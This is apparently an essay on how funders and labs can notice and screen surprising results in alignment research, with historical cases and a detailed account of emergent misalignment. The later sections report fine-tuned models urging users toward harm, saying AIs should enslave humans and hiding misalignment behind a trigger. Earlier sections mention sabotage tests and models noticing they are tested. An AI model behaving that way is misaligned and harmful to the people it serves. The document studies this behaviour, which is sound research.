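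Funders would do better to set the length of a grant by attempts than by years. On Manso's argument, a researcher needs enough time to fail, learn something and try again. This took years in a 1990s biology laboratory because the experiments were slow. A team that can test an idea on a language model in two weeks might have enough time in a year, while a mathematician might still need three years. The funder could ask each applicant how long one serious attempt would take and set the renewal date to allow at least two attempts.

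A long commitment also ties up money that could go elsewhere. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to find breakthroughs is to start many projects and end the unpromising ones early. Nintil replies that researchers choose what to propose partly by how long they will have. If funders end projects early, people with slow ideas won't apply, and a model with a fixed set of projects leaves out this effect. Both points could be right in alignment, where ending projects early may suit quick experiments but would discourage theorists.

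The last $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on growth instead of results, so a failed idea wouldn't automatically cost the organisation money. In Manso's terms, this tolerates early failure. But the growth condition could still encourage caution if a team with a settled agenda finds it easier to hire or to justify buying more computing power.

Support for winding down costs less than it appears to, because most teams won't need it. Suppose a team costs $2 million a year and has a 30% chance of losing its grant after three years. Six months of support would cost up to $1 million, but the expected cost is $300,000, or 5% of the original grant. This support lets the team try risky research without endangering its members' next few months of salary.

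The strongest argument against it is that good alignment researchers can often find another job quickly, so the money may protect people who don't much need it. It could also keep a weak team together too long. The protection would matter more for an organisation with a single source of money, such as Resolution, which says Coefficient Giving will be its only funder to start with. The funder would also get more for its money if it asked for a written account of what failed, since other teams could then avoid repeating the work.

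### Habits inside a laboratory

Generous grant terms achieve little if a team is too busy to notice anything odd. Wendy Ross, a psychologist at London Metropolitan University who studies serendipity, told The Scientist that time, space and resources seem to matter in pursuing a chance observation. She thinks administrative work is taking much of that time away from academics. She also said there isn't enough evidence to tell whether open-minded people are more likely to pursue such observations.

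Giving everyone 10% of the week to follow up surprising results is simple, but half a day each Friday is a poor way to investigate something that needs ten days of continuous work. That 10% amounts to about five weeks a year for each person. A lab leader could instead let anyone who sees a strange result take two of those weeks immediately, without first persuading a manager that the result is important.

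Protected time usually fails because people give it up when a deadline approaches. The leader could check for this by recording how many weeks people claim. If nobody has used any after six months, either the team has seen nothing unusual or people don't believe they are allowed to stop their main work.

Another useful habit is reading raw model outputs as well as scores. Suppose a team tests whether a model will sabotage a task, and an automatic grader flags sabotage in 3% of cases. The transcripts might also show that the model often guessed it was being tested or misunderstood the instructions, and neither would appear in the score.

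The number of transcripts to read depends on how rare a behaviour the team wants to catch. If something odd happens in 2% of transcripts, reading 50 random ones gives a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 150 gives a 95% chance. If it happens in one in a thousand, the team would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance. It then makes more sense to read transcripts that are unusual in some way, such as the longest, those that two graders disagreed about, and those where the model failed an easy task.

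Reading transcripts takes time, and people who read enough of them will always find something that looks strange. But a researcher can read 150 short transcripts in a day or two, far less time than the several months they might spend on the wrong explanation of a score. Having someone outside the project read some of them also helps, because the people who designed the experiment know what they expect to see.

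Labs can also leave a project's exact question open for a limited period. For example, a team with nine months to study monitoring could spend the first month trying rough versions of four monitors on several models. It would then write down which question it will pursue and what result would make it stop. This record helps the team avoid presenting a pattern it found by searching as something it had predicted.

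Manso's reasoning supports exploring at the start of a project. In the two-year example, the researcher should try the new method only if it has at least a 48% chance of being good. If the researcher had five more years to use the method instead of one, a 25% chance would be enough. A month of exploration leaves less time for the rest of the project, though, so a team with a tight deadline and a well-tested method may do better to skip it.

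The same calculation applies to a group. Suppose one member of a five-person team tries the new method in the first year while the other four keep using the conventional one. If all five can adopt the new method in the second year, the threshold is again 25%. So it can make sense for a team to let one person pursue something that wouldn't be worth pursuing for any member working alone, as long as the others will change course if it works.

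That condition is harder to meet in larger teams, and the advantage that Murayama and colleagues found for projects managed by a leading scientist also shrank as teams grew. A manager can't easily ask 40 people to change when they have all built their work around one method. But Howard Hughes laboratories typically had 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, so a group doesn't seem to need to be tiny to follow a surprise. A large alignment organisation could divide its staff into groups of about five and let each redirect part of its time and computing budget. Work that needs a lot of shared engineering will be harder to divide.

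Ross also recommends talking about negative results, because serendipity often starts as a failure and people tend to avoid discussing failures. A lab could begin its weekly meeting with results that nobody can explain. This takes little time, and two people may discover that they have seen the same odd behaviour in different experiments. It will only work if the leader sometimes presents a failure too.

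### When AI agents run the experiments

Much of this advice assumes that a person runs the experiment and sees what happens, which is becoming less common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results vary greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

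People still seem to make most of the larger decisions. Earlier OpenAI figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* indicate that agents were seldom asked to do high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene more than half the time.

Agents make it much cheaper to follow a surprise. A researcher who sees an odd result in the morning might have an agent repeat the experiment on three other models by the evening. This makes permission to redirect money more valuable, since even a small flexible budget can pay for many tests. Faster trials also allow earlier reviews and affect how much a funder should spend on exploration. But agents could save less on new kinds of experiment, which often need complex code, than on repeats of familiar ones. They can also be expensive,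 and according to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day.

When agents run experiments, researchers may never see the odd result. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train 200 versions of a model and report which one scores highest on a safety test. The agent returns a correct table of scores. Twelve of the models have also started adding strange warnings to unrelated answers, but the table doesn't include this because the researcher didn't ask about it. A graduate student doing the same work by hand would have been slower, but might have seen the warnings while checking that the code worked.

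The 79% success rate for monitoring training runs doesn't show whether agents would notice something like this, because an agent can complete an assigned check perfectly and still miss something nobody told it to look for. Agents may still become better than people at noticing oddities, since they can read every transcript and don't get bored. A lab can measure how well its own agents notice them.

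One way to test the agent is to plant known oddities in the data. The lab could hide 20 of them among 1,000 transcripts, covering several kinds of strange behaviour, and ask the agent for a normal report without telling it about them. If the report includes 16, the agent catches about 80% of oddities like those. The lab also has to count false alarms. With five real oddities in 1,000 transcripts, an agent that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 54 flags, four of them correct. At half an hour per transcript, checking every flag would take a researcher 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 transcripts.

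Planted examples only cover the kinds of oddity that someone has thought of, so an agent might catch all of them and still miss a new kind. People should therefore keep reading some transcripts at random. The lab should also save the raw outputs so that researchers can return to them with better questions, since storing text costs little compared with running the experiment again.

A researcher could also instruct every agent to end its report with the three results it finds hardest to explain and a description of anything it discarded or repaired. An agent that fixes a failed run without mentioning it may have removed the only sign of a surprise. But agents asked for three odd results will probably supply three every time, even when there is nothing strange to report. A second agent, built on a different company's model and not told what the experiment was for, might catch some of what the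 first one missed.

Agents could also narrow what the whole field studies. If 50 teams ask the same two or three models what to try after a strange result, they may receive similar suggestions, and their projects could become likely to succeed or fail together without anyone noticing. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing down their own explanations before asking an agent for ideas. A funder could compare the follow-up experiments in its grantees' reports and look for ideas that recur across them.

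Researchers could use the time that agents save to read more transcripts and pursue more of the strange things they find, or they could launch ten times as many experiments and read less about each one. Grant terms affect this choice. A funder who counts completed experiments at the annual review will encourage researchers to launch more of them. Asking what surprised the team, and what it did next, gives researchers a reason to read closely and follow up on what they find.

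## Telling an important anomaly from an error

A lab that reads its raw outputs closely will find more odd results than it has the budget to investigate thoroughly. Most will be artefacts, such as a mislabelled file, a grader's misreading of an answer, or a chance pattern. But ignoring them all would mean missing the rare one that matters, so the lab needs a quick way to drop most of them early.

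### How laboratory groups treat surprises

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes spending a year in four leading American biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings. He relied on the recordings because scientists often couldn't remember how they had arrived at an idea.

Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of these meetings from three laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results, and 223 of them (53%) conflicted with their predictions. For 196 of the 223, they first blamed the method, suspecting, for example, that they had incubated something at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

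The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 surprises, and 84 came up again. Their explanations then changed, with 51 of the 84 now theoretical and 33 still about the method. They told Dunbar's team that they started by suspecting error because they knew how often experiments go wrong. That seems sensible, although the figures don't show how many of the 51 theoretical explanations were right, or whether any of the 69 surprises they didn't follow up mattered.

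Repeating an experiment didn't settle whether a surprising result was an error. More than half of the surprises that the scientists followed up recurred, and they still blamed the method for 39% of those. An incubator set to the wrong temperature, for example, will distort the result in the same way each time.

Dunbar counted 18 unexpected findings in four meetings of one laboratory. His student Lisa Baker, in *How Scientists Reason* (1994), counted 27 in what appear to be the same meetings. They probably defined unexpected findings differently, because Baker could not identify an earlier hypothesis for nine findings. By her count, 14 of the 27 led someone to propose a new hypothesis, and between four and ten of them took up most of the discussion.

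In Baker's results, unlike the later ones, people in the laboratory used unexpected findings to build theory far more often than they tried to explain them away (161 passages compared with 18). Part of the reason for the difference may be that Baker counted passages of talk, so a few exciting findings could dominate the total, whereas Fugelsang and colleagues counted each finding once. The laboratories were also different.

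Dunbar found that scientists tended to ignore a surprise if it came early in a project and conflicted only with an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention if it contradicted a central belief of their field or came late. A team could therefore keep a simple list of early surprises, since those are the ones it is most likely to forget.

Experts seem naturally inclined to examine anomalies once they have noticed them. In *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, Trickett, Trafton and colleagues filmed two astronomers and a physicist examining their own data. The astronomers returned to each anomaly an average of 7.6 times within the same stretch of discussion, compared with 1.5 times for each expected feature. But the study covered only two sessions, one of 53 minutes and one of 15, so it is little more than an illustration.

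Researchers who suspect error may also dismiss important anomalies. *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, a handbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Michael Gorman warned people that some of their data might be wrong. They then tended to dismiss as error any data that contradicted their favourite hypothesis. Other researchers have not confirmed this result, but the danger is easy to see in AI research, where researchers can nearly always blame a possible bug.

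### The noise in the Bell Labs antenna

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, found that their antenna picked up more microwave noise than they could account for. Radio astronomers measure such noise as a temperature. Their paper *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (1965) reports a total of 6.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) when the antenna pointed straight up. The atmosphere contributed 2.3 kelvin, and losses in the antenna and radiation from the ground contributed about 0.9, which left 3.5 kelvin, give or take 1, unexplained.

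They went through the possible causes one at a time. They tilted the antenna to look through more air and so measured how much of the noise came from the atmosphere. They covered the seams with aluminium tape, and nothing changed. They set up a small transmitter at ten places on the ground to see how much radiation leaked in from below, and found too little to matter. The excess was the same in every direction and did not vary between July and the following April, whereas one might expect noise from the Sun or our own galaxy to vary. They also scrubbed out years of pigeon droppings, which made no significant difference.

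Penzias and Wilson had no theory for what remained. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, a few miles away, had one and was starting to build a receiver to look for radiation left over from the Big Bang. Penzias heard about this and phoned Dicke, who hung up and told his colleagues that somebody had beaten them to it. The radiation is now known as the cosmic microwave background, and Penzias and Wilson won a Nobel Prize for finding it.

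At least four people had recorded it earlier. The table follows the account in *The Discovery of the CMB*, a history published by the Jodrell Bank observatory.

| Observer | Result | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew McKellar, 1941 | Molecules between the stars at 2.3 K | He doubted that the temperature meant much, and worked mainly on comets |
| Émile Le Roux, 1955 | 3 K from the whole sky, give or take 2 | The margin of error was nearly as large as the result |
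| Tigran Shmaonov, 1957 | 4 K, give or take 3 | The same |
| Ed Ohm, 1961 | An unexplained 3.3 K | He was calibrating an antenna for satellite communications, and the excess was small compared with his uncertainties |

Ohm used the same antenna as Penzias and Wilson and got nearly the same number. NASA's *Big Hiss Missed by Others* says he assumed the extra noise came from the antenna. He was reasonable not to make much of a result with weak statistical support, as *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007) argues. Penzias and Wilson could be more confident that the discrepancy was real because they compared the antenna with a helium-cooled reference source whose temperature they knew.

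McKellar's result was overlooked for a different reason. An existing explanation gave nearly the right number, which made the anomaly look normal, and nobody checked whether the explanation applied. Walter Adams, the astronomer who had made the observations, thought the result agreed well with a published estimate of about 3 K for the warmth of starlight in space. But that estimate was for starlight at all wavelengths together. At the one wavelength these molecules respond to, starlight would warm them to about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

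People who had the theory didn't have the data to confirm it. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted in 1948 that the radiation would have a temperature of about 5 K, but the specialists they consulted told them that nobody could measure it. In 1964 two Soviet physicists looking for evidence of it misread Ohm's paper, thinking he had attributed the excess to the atmosphere when he had already subtracted the atmosphere's share.

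Wright recounts in *A Century of Cosmology* that, once the theory and the data were together, astronomers went back to McKellar's molecules. Within seven months they had shown that the molecules gave the same temperature as Penzias and Wilson's antenna, at a wavelength almost thirty times shorter. The match was evidence against a fault in the antenna, which could not have affected molecules in space.

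A funder could keep a shared list of results that its grantees can't explain, with enough detail for a stranger to repeat them. This would help the people who found the results meet people with theories. Such a list would quickly fill with artefacts, so it should include only results that have come up at least twice.

### A trace that kept time with the stars

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was checking miles of paper charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed a bit of "scruff". *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) describes how she recognised it as something new. It came back every day, but in step with the stars instead of the Sun.

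The Earth turns once relative to the stars in 23 hours and 56 minutes, so a source in the sky appears about four minutes earlier each day, or two hours earlier after a month. Interference from a car or a factory would normally follow the 24-hour day. Bell therefore learned much more from the timing of the repeats than from the repetition itself. She later found that the signal consisted of regular pulses roughly a second apart.

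Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, had wanted her to concentrate on her thesis. The group considered and dismissed the idea that the pulses were signals from another civilisation, and astronomers soon concluded that they came from rapidly spinning neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had suggested more than thirty years earlier that such stars might exist, but neither Bell nor Hewish knew of their paper.

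An American air force officer, Charles Schisler, independently found about ten of these pulsars at a missile-warning radar in Alaska. He had learned to navigate by the stars as a bomber pilot, so he recognized that a signal returning every 23 hours and 56 minutes came from among the stars. His work stayed secret for decades. Bell used the same test, and both could apply it without knowing what a pulsar was.

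The telescope existed because of an earlier anomaly. In 1962 and 1963 another Cambridge student, Margaret Clark, saw the signals from some radio sources flicker every second or two, especially near the Sun. Senior colleagues thought her equipment was faulty. She persuaded them that the flickering was real, and it turned out to come from gas streaming out of the Sun. Hewish designed his new telescope to study the flickering, so it had to record very rapid changes.

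Clark could see the flicker only because her equipment responded faster than usual. Most telescopes of the time would have averaged it away, which is another reason for an AI lab to save its raw outputs as well as the mean score.

### How chemists missed fission and then found it

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced new radioactive substances. Chemical tests showed that one of them was not uranium or any of several slightly lighter elements. The group concluded that this substance might be element 93, heavier than any element then known. The group did not test for much lighter elements, because physicists thought a neutron could at most chip a small piece off a nucleus.

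That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack argued that Fermi's group should have ruled out every known element, and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. She was right, but she did no experiment to support the idea, and almost nobody pursued it.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were studying what they believed was radium produced by the same reaction. They had used barium to extract it from the solution, but then couldn't separate the two. To check whether their method had failed, they ran the same separation with genuine radium, and it worked. The product had to be barium, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium.

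Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could behave like a drop of liquid and split in two, releasing a great deal of energy. In January 1939 Frisch detected the energetic fragments with an electrical instrument, independently of the chemical evidence.

Fermi's group ruled out alternatives carefully but considered too few of them. Hahn and Strassmann avoided that problem by testing their method on a case where they already knew the answer. Similarly, if a monitoring tool unexpectedly finds no deception in a model, an AI lab can run the tool on a model it has trained to deceive.

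### Two false alarms

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which slightly brightened a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen. Dozens of other scientists saw the effect too. X-rays and radioactivity were recent discoveries, so another new radiation seemed plausible, although no theory required one.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observers kept reporting the spectrum. They were apparently seeing what they expected, since changes in a very faint light are hard to judge by eye. Observers in many places had reported the effect many times, but they had always known what should happen.

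The neutrino case involved much better instruments. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy roughly 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The team estimated that the effect was about six times the uncertainty. If correct, the result would have overturned a basic principle of physics.

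One suspected source of error was the long pulses of particles, which could make it hard to tell when each neutrino had started. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, and the neutrinos still arrived early, but this test used the same clocks and cables as the first. Early in 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that delayed a timing signal, and a clock that ran slightly fast. ICARUS, another experiment in the same Italian laboratory with its own timing system, found that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

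Theory was more useful here than it had been for the microwave background. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had outpaced light by as much as OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before it. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't conclusive, but it was a good reason to keep looking for a fault.

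Researchers have also passed up searches because theory suggested they would find nothing. Kellermann and colleagues describe how a US observatory turned down a 1968 proposal to search for radio signals from water in space because calculations suggested the signals would be too weak. Another team then found remarkably strong signals with a much smaller telescope. A result that conflicts with good theory deserves a lower starting probability of being real, but a team can still afford a $500 test of it.

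### What the famous stories leave out

People remember the cases of Bell, Clark and Penzias, like the stories in Merton's archive, because they ended well, so these cases don't show that scientists should generally trust their instruments and persist. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, call this a "publication bias". Suppose 1,000 students each spend a month on a strange trace, and ten of them make a discovery. The histories will contain ten stories of rewarded persistence and probably nothing about the other 990 students.

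Histories of discovery also leave out the many times a supervisor suspected a loose cable and was right, though Clark's senior colleagues were wrong to blame her equipment. A few real discoveries are missing too, as Schisler's was until the military declassified it.

Surprising results may also be less reliable than others. Social Science Space's *We found only a third of top drawer psych studies reliable* (2015) reports that when a large project repeated published psychology experiments, surprising findings were less likely to hold up. Psychology had particular problems then, including rewards for dazzling results, but alignment researchers can also win attention with an alarming finding.

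The histories are therefore a poor guide to how often an anomaly is worth pursuing, but they are more useful for showing which tests separated real effects from artefacts. Dunbar's recordings are better evidence of how often surprises recur, because they include results that led to nothing. However, they cover only a few laboratories and don't show how many surprises were important.

### Five questions, cheapest first

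Suppose a graduate student notices that a language model refuses harmful requests less often when the prompt also contains a long table of numbers. The model refuses 95% of 200 requests without the table and 70% of 200 requests with it. The student could ask the following questions, stopping as soon as an answer suggests the anomaly isn't worth pursuing.

1. Would it change what people do if it were true? Developers would want to fix this weakness, so it would. If the table only made the model's answers slightly longer, the student could note it down and move on.
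2. Is it large? A gap of 25 percentage points is about seven times the standard error here, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Le Roux's 3 K was only one and a half times his margin of error. But OPERA's result also looked large by this measure, because its stated uncertainty did not include the loose cable.
3. Does it recur? The student should run the test again with new requests and new tables, and look at when the effect appears as well as whether it does. An effect that occurs only when one particular server handles the request probably has a dull cause.
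4. Does it survive a change of instrument or model? The instrument here includes the code and whoever or whatever decides that an answer counts as a refusal. A person who doesn't know which prompts contained a table could grade some of the answers, which guards against the mistake behind N-rays. The student can then try another company's model.
5. Does removing the suspected cause remove it? The student could replace the numbers with ordinary text of the same length. If refusals stay low, the cause is the length of the prompt and not the numbers, which would still be worth knowing. If refusals stay low even with no extra text at all, something is wrong with the experiment.

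A result that doesn't replicate on a second model may still be real. The first model may have a weakness that the second lacks, and that weakness would still matter if millions of people used the first model. Researchers can better test whether the effect is real by rerunning the experiment on the first model with different code or a different grader. Testing other models shows how general the effect is.

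Rarer behaviour takes more transcripts to spot and more runs to reproduce. If a model does something strange once in 1,000 runs, another 100 runs will probably miss it even if it is real, so a failed attempt to reproduce it is informative only if it included enough runs to be likely to find the behaviour.

### What it costs to screen 100 oddities

This example uses made-up costs and probabilities to show how a series of cheap and expensive tests can work together. A lab has collected 100 oddities, each with a 1% chance of being real and important, so on average one is worth finding and 99 are artefacts.

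The lab first repeats each experiment, which costs $500. A real effect passes this test 90% of the time and an artefact 20% of the time. Results that pass go on to a $5,000 test with a different model and grader. Results that pass both go on to a $50,000 experiment that removes the suspected cause, perhaps by training a version of the model without it. A real effect passes each of the second and third tests 80% of the time and an artefact 10%.

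| Stage | Real effects left | Artefacts left | Chance that a survivor is real | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 99 | 1% | – |
| After the repeat | 0.90 | 19.80 | 4% | $50,000 |
| After the change of model and grader | 0.72 | 1.98 | 27% | $103,500 |
| After removing the cause | 0.58 | 0.20 | 74% | $135,000 |

Passing a test multiplies the odds that the effect is real by the pass rate for real effects divided by the pass rate for artefacts. That ratio is 4.5 for the repeat and 8 for each of the other two tests, so passing all three multiplies the odds by 288, from 1:99 to about 2.9:1.

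The whole process costs $288,500 and confirms 0.58 real effects on average. Each real effect confirmed therefore costs about $500,000, or 2.5% of the foundation's $20 million annual budget. The lab would have to screen about 174 oddities to confirm one real effect, on average, and a quarter of the results that pass every test would still be artefacts.

The order of the tests matters a great deal, because running the same three in reverse would cost the lab $5 million for the first one alone. Repeats account for only $50,000 of the total, so even if AI agents made them free, the lab would save only about 17%. It might well lose that saving by producing more oddities to check.

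The lab also loses 42% of the real effects. It could recover some by rerunning a failed test when the effect would be very important if true. It could also stop early, after the change of model and grader. By then it has spent about $213,000 for each real effect still on the list, though only 27% of the results on that list are real. Those odds may be enough to justify a simple precaution, such as warning other teams. A lab considering abandoning an agenda because of the result should pay for the last test.

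Choosing what to screen can make more difference than any of these changes. If asking about size and importance doubles the starting chance to 2%, the final chance rises to 85% and the cost per real effect falls to about $280,000. An oddity that has passed the repeat then has about an 8% chance of being real and important, close to the one in ten assumed earlier for the $20,000 follow-up awards. If the starting chance is only 0.1%, a result that passes every test has only a 22% chance of being real and important, and each real effect costs about $4.4 million. Nobody knows the true starting chance for alignment, so a lab should record how its own oddities turn out.

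The question about importance has to come first because the other tests can't filter out trivial results. If five of the 99 unwanted results are real but trivial, they will pass those tests as easily as an important one, and only about 16% of the results left at the end will matter.

### When the tests share a fault

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the tests are independent, so that passing one makes an artefact no more likely to pass the next. OPERA's short-pulse test was not independent of its earlier measurement because both relied on the same cable. In AI research, three tests may share a grader, a set of prompts or a few lines of code.

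Suppose one of the 99 artefacts comes from a bug in code that all three tests use, so that artefact passes all of them, while the other 98 behave as before. An expected 0.58 real effects still survive the last test, but so do about 1.2 artefacts instead of 0.2. The chance that a survivor is real falls from 74% to 33%, or to 10% if there are five such artefacts.

| Case | Chance that a final survivor is real | Cost per real effect confirmed |
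|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 74% | $500,000 |
| Half of artefacts pass the repeat | 54% | $1.0 million |
| One artefact in 99 passes every test | 33% | $590,000 |
| Five artefacts in 99 pass every test | 10% | $960,000 |

The second row may be the most realistic for a lab that repeats an experiment without changing anything. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, 55% of the surprises that scientists followed up appeared again. Some of those were presumably real, but the scientists' explanations suggest that many were not. When artefacts survive the repeat this often, the lab has to run the $5,000 test on many more of them.

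A shared bug costs less money but does more harm, because it leaves the lab confident in something false. More tests don't help if they use the same code. Repeating the OPERA measurement twenty times with the same loose cable would only have made the result look more certain.

The lab can avoid most of this by having someone write new code for the $5,000 test, ideally someone who has read a description of the result but not the original program. If the artefact from the shared bug then has the usual 10% chance of passing each later test, the share of final survivors that are real returns from a third to about 74%. Even if the new code doubled the price of that test to $10,000, the cost per real effect would be about $700,000, or about $110,000 more than with the shared bug.

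Repeating a test on another company's model may not rule out an error, because the two models may have learned from much of the same text and the lab may use one AI system to grade both. Before paying for the $50,000 test, a lab can list everything the earlier tests had in common and ask whether a fault in any one item could have produced the result. It should then start by changing the item most likely to be at fault.

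## Anomalies in AI research that were followed up, missed or created by accident

The best-documented anomaly in alignment research is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from one narrow task to unrelated ones. Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, found it with several colleagues while studying something else.

### How a self-rating led to emergent misalignment

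The researchers originally wanted to know whether a model can describe behaviour it picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes an early experiment in which they trained models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples did not contain words like "risk", but when the researchers asked a model how it made decisions, it described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

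They then tried the same thing with computer code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for code followed by an answer with a security flaw that nobody pointed out. When the researchers asked the resulting model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave 15, which fitted the earlier finding.

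Betley's team also asked the model to rate its own alignment, and it gave 40. Betley explained that models had described their learned behaviour pretty well up to then, so the team thought it should find out whether this one really was misaligned (quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*).

Betley mentioned the score to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist. According to Quanta Magazine, she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The researchers could reasonably have concluded that the self-rating was wrong, but they went on to try harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The model recommended taking expired medication, wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to have him killed.

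In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 5.9%. At that rate, someone who asked a single question would probably have seen nothing wrong, but asking 20 would have given them about a 70% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

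### Narrowing down the cause

The team then varied the training to see what mattered.

| What the model learned from | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | No misalignment | Training on code is not enough to cause the effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a security class | Misalignment mostly disappears | The apparent motive matters as well as the code |
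| Examples of complying with harmful requests | The model complies, but does not become broadly misaligned | The effect differs from ordinary "jailbreaking", which removes a model's refusals |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misalignment appears only with the trigger | A tester who doesn't know the trigger would miss it |
| Number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, without the instruction | Misalignment, mainly when the question's format resembles the training data | The effect doesn't need code |
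| Insecure code, given to a model that nobody had yet trained as an assistant | Misalignment | The effect is not just a reversal of safety training |

The second control is the most informative because it keeps the code the same and changes only the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues concluded that what matters is the assistant's apparent intent. The third control also helps explain the napalm refusal. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so the obvious first test checked for the wrong kind of misbehaviour.

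Within days of the first preprint, in February 2025, several commentators suggested that the training had inverted the rules OpenAI had taught GPT-4o. thezvi put testing a model without assistant training at the top of a list of follow-ups, and the team had done this by April. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that such models were also affected, and more strongly than models with assistant training when both were tested in the same way. Because the models without assistant training answered every question with code, the researchers had to hide each question inside a programming task.

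### What made the discovery possible

Several choices mattered, and most of them took little effort. The researchers asked a question that their project didn't strictly need. They took the answer seriously because similar answers had already proved accurate when they knew the truth, much as Hahn and Strassmann trusted their separation after testing it on real radium. When they found nothing on the first check, they tried a different sort of question.

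They also had a model strong enough to show the effect. The smaller GPT-4o mini gave no misaligned answers unless the researchers asked for code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer than GPT-4o. A team that could afford to train only small models on this dataset might well have missed the effect. The later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. OpenAI supplied computing credits through its programme for outside researchers, Open Philanthropy funded Betley and Evans, and their teammate Daniel Tan took part through MATS. This is consistent with the case for giving independent researchers access to frontier models, although one success can't show how often such access is useful.

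At least one other group had already seen something similar. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, write that models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions became toxic, and that the phenomenon got its name later. Similarly, several people recorded the cosmic microwave background before anyone established what it was.

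Vaugrante and colleagues also tested the reliability of the original clue, a model's rating of itself. They made GPT-4.1 models of three sizes misaligned, then trained them back towards good behaviour, and asked them to rate themselves at each stage. Across 15 models, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But in the smaller models, the retraining improved the self-ratings more than the behaviour. Asking a model about itself is therefore an easy way to detect misalignment, but it doesn't reliably show that retraining has removed it.

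### Whether anyone could have predicted it

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted emergent misalignment. Before releasing the paper, his team gave researchers who hadn't seen the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Overall, the researchers found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

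The survey turned out to be useful because many people said after publication that the result was obvious. Evans called the survey small, so it doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted the result. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but said he was still surprised. thezvi thought the closest precursor was a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. That finding fits with emergent misalignment, but nobody had used it to predict that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis.

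Other labs could easily copy the survey. Writing down a dozen possible outcomes and sending them to colleagues takes perhaps an afternoon. A record of what people expected helps researchers judge whether a result was a surprise, because results can seem more surprising or more obvious in hindsight than they were.

A funder could not have asked for this discovery in a call for proposals, since nobody knew there was anything to find. In Yaqub's terms it was Walpolian, because the researchers were working on one problem and found the answer to another. But the project had a clear question, and working on it produced both the strange model and the reason to believe its self-rating.

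### Replications and the best explanation so far

Other researchers soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models from several companies.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight more subjects, from car maintenance to mathematics. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. Their grader rewarded bad advice. This was useful because earlier experiments had trained models to imitate bad answers written by another model, which might have passed on more than the narrow behaviour.

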